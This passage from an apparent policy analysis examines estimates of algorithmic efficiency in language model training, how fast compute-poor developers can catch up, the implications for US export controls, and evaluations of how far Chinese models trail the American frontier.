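Estimates from 2026 haven't resolved the disagreement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods of the sample. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, since the midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart.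 On a mathematics test the factor was 11, or about 4.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI reviewed the literature in 2026 and put its best guess for the reduction in compute at tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This is an informed judgement, and Epoch tried to include training after pretraining, which the statistical studies mostly leave out.

The table shows what each rate would mean for a result that first took 10²⁶ FLOP.

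| Estimate | Models covered | Annual reduction | Compute needed two years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | about 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022 to 2025, progress shared by all developers | about 3.5 times | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | leading models | about 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | judgement from several studies | about 10 times | 10²⁴ |
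| MIRI | 2023 to 2025, cheapest model at each level | 16 to 60 times | 3 × 10²² to 4 × 10²³ |

After two years, the highest and lowest rates imply compute requirements that differ by a factor of 400. Anyone whose argument relies on efficiency therefore needs to specify which rate they use and why.

### Why catching up looks so much faster

MIRI measures catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls once one model has reached it. It does not measure frontier progress, which is how much better the strongest models would become if their developers kept compute constant. Catch-up is usually faster than frontier progress.

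The first model to reach a given performance level has often used more compute than necessary. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the score levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less estimated compute. Anthropic didn't invent all the necessary methods in that week. Similarly, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year.

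But such cases explain only part of the difference. When MIRI removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also used a great deal of compute, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

Followers also know that the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's output, which is called distillation. Distillation makes a follower look more efficient than it would be alone, because the usual accounting ignores the compute that went into the stronger model. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

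Tests can also exaggerate the gain, because later developers may train specifically for a popular test and later models often reason at length before answering. In one of MIRI's checks, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, which was 7.5 months older and had used about ten times as much training compute. That is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute a year. But the newer model wrote far more tokens per answer at a similar price per token, so its higher running cost offset part of the saving in training.

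The estimated saving also depends on the target score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that newer methods seem to save little compute when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with only a little more. If the target is hard, old methods might have needed an absurd amount of compute to reach it, so the saving looks enormous.

Mertens and colleagues measured both kinds of progress with the same data. Shared methods gave a 7.5-fold gain, but the compute used to train the smallest model from a major developer to pass a fixed low score fell 50-fold in about two years. Those small models benefited from their developers' own methods as well as the shared ones.

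It seems safe to say that the compute needed to catch up falls by more than threefold a year, though MIRI's high numbers are shaky. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic called the method unreliable but still forecast a 13-fold reduction over the following year, and expected the test scores to overstate the real improvement.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

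All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training small models.

In ablation experiments, researchers replaced one component at a time of a small modern language model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements since the LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so some improvements partly duplicate one another. Including estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text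 into tokens brought the total reduction to a factor of about 76.

The method of the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that the compute needed for a given result fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the rest of that reduction came from, Gundlach's team compared LSTMs with Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes larger training runs.

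The team then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. The total gain was the product of three parts:

- Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer: 352
- Balancing model size and training text better: 3.7
- Everything else: 2.6
- Total: 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The change of design and the better balance both save more compute as training runs grow. Together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts equally. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain is only about 20-fold.

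Small developers have therefore gained much less from the same published research. A university group that trains tiny models got a 20-fold improvement from better methods in about a decade, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement it would have gotten from hardware under Moore's law. Small developers also have a harder time telling which new methods are worth using, because a method can look mediocre in a small trial and excel in a large run, or the reverse. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that looked good only at small scale.

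The leading Chinese developers are not small in this sense, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 times the compute to which the study extended its trends. For them, the important question is whether savings keep growing between roughly 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters. The study extrapolated its LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the measured slope would change the factor of 352 considerably. It may also have underestimated LSTMs, because there was less guidance on how to scale them well.

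*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nonetheless treats the finding as conclusive. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as long as a developer has enough compute to use them, so progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. The small experiments can't establish that the real world is close to this extreme, but they show that it is risky to apply one efficiency rate to developers of every size.

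They also show that the rate depends on the method used for comparison. Suppose a mixture-of-experts Transformer always needs half the compute of an ordinary one. Its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, but its advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, only because developers keep training larger models. A fast historical rate measured against an obsolete design therefore doesn't guarantee further savings over current methods.

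### Where the savings come from

Mixture-of-experts architectures cut training compute roughly in half, according to earlier studies that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed. Sparse attention, in which a model relates each token to only some earlier tokens, saves much more on long texts than on short ones, because attention is a larger share of the work on long texts. V4-Pro's large savings over V3.2 at a million tokens of context come partly from its attention design.

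DeepSeek's 8-bit training method could cut the time spent on arithmetic by roughly half at most. It doesn't reduce the number of operations, so studies that count training FLOP miss this gain. They also miss gains from software such as FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data to and from memory.

**Data.** Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model design. They took a published training method and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering. The 2019 collection contained web pages that had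 received enough votes on Reddit, while the 2025 one used a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Using the newest data and the newest design together cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. The six-year figure is far below the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate gains from data and design, and the annual figure is below the baseline of three. Patel and Han say possible reasons include the small scale of their experiments and their choice of ten fairly easy tests. They also suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and that filtering the same web pages more and more carefully will eventually stop helping.

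Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) also attributes most of the past gain in efficiency to data. But it suggests that architecture has begun to contribute more, and cites DeepSeek's attention method as an example.

**Training after pretraining.** Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. An older review put the gain from individual techniques of this kind at 5 to 30 times. These figures are hard to combine with the others because they depend heavily on the task and reasoning models use more compute per answer. Companies also publish little about the compute they use at this stage.

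### Cheaper to train or cheaper to use?

A model can be cheap to train but expensive to run, as Qwen3-30B-A3B was. The opposite is also common. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would be optimal for training alone, because small models cost less to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run whole tests on different models between April 2024 and November 2025. Prices per token would have been misleading, since newer models often generate many more tokens.

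The next table shows how fast the price of a given score fell each year among models that offered the best value at the time, with 90% confidence intervals. The last two columns cover only open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

| Test | Annual price reduction, all models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
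|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 times | 3.3 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32) | too little data | too little data |

The researchers attribute the remaining factor of about three to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. The programming result is so uncertain that those prices might not have fallen at all. Prices for the highest science scores fell about 31-fold a year, while those for the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

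This threefold rate matches the historical rate for pretraining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as agreement between two measures of efficiency and pools them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that such figures measure different things. The objection is convincing, because a developer can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on its training, so the match may be a coincidence.

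While the price of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen at once. For example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes a hundred times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much to reach. The exact rate of increase is uncertain because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test.

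Higher spending also explains some of the apparent progress. On the science test, scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics and programming tests. The researchers suggest reinforcement learning may have improved those skills without making each answer much more expensive.

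## Do efficiency gains let a developer with less compute catch up?

Training a model to reach a fixed score gets cheaper every year, which helps a developer with little compute. But setting a new record gets more expensive, and richer rivals can use the same efficiency methods to set the next one. Whether a developer with less compute can catch up therefore depends partly on whether that means reaching a fixed level or matching the current best.

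### Why a small budget might be enough

Developers publish many of their methods, so a poorer rival can adopt them without paying for the research. Extra compute also brings diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, combine these points in a mathematical model. They compare a leading developer, which spends more every year, with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run. Both start with the same run, which would have produced a leading model in 2017. Prediction error L depends on training compute C:

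L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The first term shrinks slowly, since ten times the compute cuts it by only 30%. The model also assumes constant yearly growth:

- Hardware: 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, for both developers
- Algorithms: 2.8 times as much effective compute from each operation, for both developers
- Investment: 3.57 times as much spending, for the leader only

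The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. After t years, the difference in error is

ΔL = 1070 × [(3.92ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14ᵗ × C₀)^(−0.155)]

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader runs out of error to remove. The table works this out and adds the meek developer's lag, the time since the leader had the same error.

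| Years after the start | Leader's compute advantage | Gap in prediction error | Meek developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The two developers' errors converge, but the one with less compute falls almost six months further behind every year. Whether it is catching up therefore depends on whether we measure the gap in error or in time.

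The last row is unrealistic, because the leader would spend about $110 trillion on one training run, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. But the convergence doesn't depend on such spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping the growth in investment after five years changes the gap very little. The timing is less certain, because the gap takes about ten years to peak with an older estimate of how error falls with compute.

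The paper's real-world evidence is mixed. The best commercial models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were quickly approaching the best models at any price, which supports convergence for people who only want to use a model. For training, the researchers had to use parameter count as a rough substitute for compute. The gap seemed constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive.

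Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not keep leading capabilities from spreading, and they name US export controls among the affected policies. They acknowledge that their argument assumes models learn from a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and machine-written training data could keep giving the leading developer's models new things to learn.

Chinese developers also increase their spending, so they are not meek in this sense. DeepSeek used about three times as much pretraining compute for V4-Pro as for V3, released 16 months earlier. Chinese developers should therefore fall behind much more slowly than the $1,000 developer, if they fall behind at all.

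### When a small difference in error matters

The same researchers later qualified their argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that developers' results on any performance measure with a maximum, such as a test score capped at 100%, must eventually converge, even if the leader's compute grows much faster. But many measures have no maximum, and results on most of those do not converge. The exceptions are measures that grow more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow rate, where C is compute.

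One ability can produce both kinds of measure. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and a model fails each step with probability ε. The longest task that it completes half the time has about

n = 0.69 / ε

steps. A model that fails 1% of steps can manage about 69 of them, and one that fails 0.5% can manage about 138. Their success rates on a single step differ by half a percentage point, but the second model can do jobs twice as long. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute by the usual scaling law, so a developer with less compute could look nearly equal on a short test and remain far behind on long projects.

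Chess is the opposite case. Programs can keep improving with more compute, but any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength has no value for someone who only wants to beat people.

Fogelson and colleagues apply this distinction to export controls. Controls only delay a rival where a fixed level of ability is enough, as long as the rival's hardware and algorithms keep improving, but they can create a lasting gap where more ability is always useful. Even measures that converge in the long run can diverge for years first, so the theorem can't be used to predict much about the next few years.

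### The richer developer uses the same methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps every developer, including the one with the biggest budget.

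In one illustration, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual each spend a constant amount. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to develop a new capability. The company gets it later and the individual later still, but by then the large investor has developed more advanced capabilities, so the other two never catch up.

The leader's advantage does shrink if performance approaches a ceiling. Computers could already recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute no longer helps much. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, a slightly better model may win most of the profit.

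Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, made a similar argument in an essay about DeepSeek in January 2025. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If a new method halved the compute needed for any result, the $10 million model would solve about 46% of the tasks and the $100 million model about 66%, so the gap would stay at 20 percentage points.

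Amodei also argues that companies put the savings from efficiency gains into smarter models instead of cutting their budgets. OpenAI's rising spending on development is consistent with this. Amodei regarded DeepSeek-V3 as an expected result of falling costs. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he judged it close to American models seven to ten months older.

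He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If it was $30 million, matching the model nine months later should have cost roughly $13 million if efficiency improved threefold a year, or $5 million if it improved tenfold. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is plausible only if the improvement was close to tenfold a year or DeepSeek had some other advantage.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was campaigning for stronger export controls, so he had an interest in this reading. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that several companies could produce good reasoning models only "temporarily", and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". DeepSeek, Moonshot and others were still producing capable ones in mid-2026, so his prediction was wrong unless "good" meant as good as the best.

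Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) takes the opposite view, that scarce chips push Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods and may even speed up China's progress. DeepSeek's work on the H800 makes the claim about efficiency credible. But RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that American companies with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips can use the same discoveries to train stronger models.

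The exchange of methods may even favour US developers. DeepSeek describes its methods in detail, so OpenAI can copy them. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but, as Pilz and colleagues note, almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

### How many months behind?

Both cases fit the formula for the capability lag. A follower that uses the same methods as the leader trails by ln K / ln g years, where K is the leader's compute divided by the follower's and g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

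Suppose that the physical compute used for training grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute a factor of three, so g = 15. If the leader has 25 times as much compute, the follower is

ln 25 / ln 15 ≈ 1.19 years

or about 14 months behind. In that time the leader's effective compute also grows 25-fold, so the gap never closes.

The formula can also convert a lag into a ratio. A lag of four months implies a ratio of 15^(1/3), or about 2.5. The next table shows the lag in months for other ratios and growth rates.

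| Yearly growth of effective compute (compute × algorithms) | K = 2.5 | K = 10 | K = 25 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10 = 50 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 × 3 = 15 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 | 15 | 22 | 26 |
| 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 | 25 | 35 | 43 |

Large differences in compute produce fairly small differences in time. With g = 15, halving the follower's compute adds only about three months to its lag. An export control can therefore remove a lot of computing power and still appear to have little effect on when Chinese models are released.

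K compares the compute of two developers, so the 26-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output is a poor guide to it.

### Secret methods and slower growth

If the leader keeps some methods secret, its effective advantage is larger than K. Let S be the factor by which those methods reduce the compute it needs. Then

lag = ln(K × S) / ln g

If every new method reaches the follower a year late and algorithms improve threefold a year, S = 3, and the lag with K = 25 grows from 14 months to 19. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, S = 10, and the lag grows from 10 months to 17. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag if methods spread quickly, but it also means the leader gains more by keeping them secret.

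S can also be less than one if the follower's methods are better than the leader's. A follower with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute could lag by four months if it got about ten times as much from each operation as the leader. This wouldn't require better algorithms, because training on the leader's outputs or wasteful training by the leader would have the same effect in the formula.

Slower growth lengthens the lag even if the compute ratio stays the same. If every developer's physical compute stopped growing, g would fall to 3 and a 25-fold ratio would mean a lag of nearly three years. The leader's advantage would be no larger than before, but it would have taken longer to build up, so the follower would take longer to reach the leader's current level.

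The result is quite different if only one developer slows down:

- If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, K rises by two-thirds each year. The lag then grows by about 2.3 months a year.
- If the leader's compute only doubles each year while the follower's grows fivefold, a 25-fold gap closes in about three and a half years.

The first case is close to what supporters of export controls hope for. The yearly increase is too small to detect easily in any single model release, but it adds up to almost a year after five years.

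### How much of the difference between models does compute explain?

Mertens and colleagues tested these ideas on their 809 language models. They used a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on a result:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log C + period + developer + model

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures methods that everyone shares, the developer term captures a company's own advantages, and the model term is whatever remains. The left side is the log-odds, so the formula cannot predict scores above 100%.

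Ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to 69% (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds). Across all 809 models, though, compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance, and 47% remains unexplained. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th.

Compute matters much more for the best models, accounting for 77% of the top model's predicted performance in the first period and 88% in the last. The table compares the first and last models in two groups, the highest-scoring models and the smallest models from major developers to reach a score of 15%.

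| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Highest score: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model to reach 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantages | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Among frontier models, extra compute accounts for more than all of the improvement, because GPT-4.5 used its compute unusually inefficiently. Among small models, shared methods and developers' own advantages contributed about equally to offsetting the 50-fold fall in compute. Both sides of the dispute can find support in the study. A follower can match an old model with far less compute than the original needed, but developers have set new records mostly by using more compute.

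DeepSeek does not stand out for efficiency in these data. It got 2.3 times as much from its compute as the small developers that serve as the baseline, while Microsoft got 60 times as much. The figure is about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen models and 10 times for OpenAI, although the OpenAI estimate is so uncertain that the company may have had no advantage. A developer's advantage can come from better data or stronger models to learn from, as well as from inventions.

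The study has a serious weakness at the frontier, where companies do not disclose their compute. For GPT-4.5, the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released several months later, so it may well be too high. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would contribute about 2.2 to the log-odds rather than 2.9, which would still be by far the largest contribution. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute remained dominant when they left out the closed models with estimated compute.

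The study also leaves out reasoning models and ends in March 2025, just as reinforcement learning was becoming important, which is harder to correct for. With the ten excluded reasoning models added, progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the biggest factor. The study's measure of compute also leaves out what a reasoning model uses while answering, so it would understate the contribution of compute to newer models.

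### Does it take much compute to invent better methods?

A developer with little compute could compensate by inventing better methods, as long as the research doesn't need too many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

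Many innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a single H100 could repeat them in about 32 hours at 35% utilisation. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. Some of these, such as methods for dividing a model among hundreds of processors, still need many chips for a short time.

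Barnett finds that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. He concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

However, the total compute needed for innovations that required a significant amount of it grew 2.53-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a month on the equivalent of 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation. That many chips would slightly exceed the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, but is only a tenth of the 10,000 H200s that each of several Chinese internet companies had received.

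These figures probably understate how much compute a successful research programme needs. They leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work by closed developers. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed experiments that used less compute.

The list also shows how widely methods spread. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and that count may be too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. A follower can therefore benefit from a great deal of research that it lacked the resources to do itself, but only while other developers continue to publish.

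### Can more researchers replace compute?

China might also make up for scarce chips by employing more researchers, who could choose and design experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is an attempt to measure whether this works. The paper is about whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, but the answer also matters for a developer with limited compute.

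The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If it is above one, a company can largely replace compute with labour. If it is near zero, the company needs both in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four developers responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages:

ln(K_res / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

K_res is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The data are 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

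This gave σ = 2.58, which means that researchers can replace compute fairly easily. But small trials can mislead, so experiments may need to grow along with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of near-full-scale experiments a company could run instead of its total research compute. This lowered σ to −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can hardly replace compute at all.

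The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Nobody publishes research compute by year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they admit, this practically assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second result. The first result is not robust either, since calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just below one.

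Later work has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model the shortage of experimental compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experiments, inference and training as separate areas where a compute shortage could slow progress.

Even if labour can replace compute, the advantage may not go to the country with more engineers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers a company can run, and the number of AI researchers depends on compute. As AI systems take over more research, a developer with more chips gets more labour as well as more experiments.

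### When would compute stop being decisive?

Compute would matter much less if most valuable uses required only a fixed level of ability. A company that wants software to answer routine customer questions may not care whether a better model exists. The same could be true of some dangerous abilities. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon, where most of the harm may come once a model is good enough to do it at all. Export controls could then delay the spread of the ability, giving time to prepare defences, but not prevent it.

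Where rivals compete directly, reaching a fixed level of capability is not enough. A cyberattack has to defeat current defences, and a military planner needs a system that can cope with the opponent's. Compute would stop being decisive here only if the leader could no longer turn more compute into better performance, or if followers kept gaining more from new methods than the leader did. A single breakthrough by a follower would not be enough, because the leader could copy it.

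The follower's compute would also have to grow as fast as the leader's, because the lag grows whenever K does. A leader that ran out of money or electricity could lose its advantage even if the follower's methods didn't improve.

A developer that met all these conditions would still need chips to serve its users. Pilz and colleagues note that even when models reach a performance ceiling, a company with more compute can run more copies of them or run them faster.

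## How far behind are Chinese models, and what accounts for it?

A developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute should trail by about 14 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Most measurements from 2026 put Chinese models only four to eight months behind the best American ones. Foreign chips, published methods, training on American models' answers and the way people measure the lag all help to explain the difference.

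### The lag on general tests

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. In October 2025 it had found a lag of three months, or 7 points. In the spring of 2026 the open-weight lag was also a reasonable measure of China's position, because the best open-weight model on the index was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly less.

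An increase from three months to four is too small to count as a trend. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025 (150.0), and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. Much of this uncertainty probably moves all the scores together, but the rest could easily change the estimated lag by a month. Release dates add more noise, because the lag grows every day until a follower releases its next model.

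Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes another widely used index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts its scores into a lag in months by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open one. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. This lag measures how much earlier an American model reached the Chinese model's score, not how long the Chinese developer will need to reach the current leader.

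Some reports express the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives 2.7%, from Stanford's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. Percentages like these can hide large differences, because many tests are now too easy to separate the best models. On one mathematics test that the US government ran in April, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

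### What government testers found

Those two results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) put V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners have to compare students who answered different questions. CAISI assumes that a model solves a task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

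where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. It then finds the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of five fields, and converts capability into points. Every 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. V4-Pro received 800 and GPT-5.5 received 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4-Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

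In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was eight months older. In the tests DeepSeek chose, it looked comparable to models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public.

CAISI is not a disinterested party. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST, the agency that houses it. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that a political agenda may be involved, noting that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap in May 2026 while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. But CAISI's next overall result was more favorable to China. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

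Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, and also let models attack simulated company networks. In one network, a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

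AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns that the result doesn't cover other abilities or predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

GLM-5.2 went through most of these evaluations, so it shows how much the lag depends on the test.

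| Measure of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Comparable American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Two months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

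### Has the lag grown?

No series gives clear evidence of growth up to the summer of 2026.

| Series | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open against closed models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) |
| AISI, cyber | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |
| CAISI, all fields | 8 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |

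CAISI's series has especially few data points. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found the model weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at long programming and cyber tasks but did not give a lag in months.

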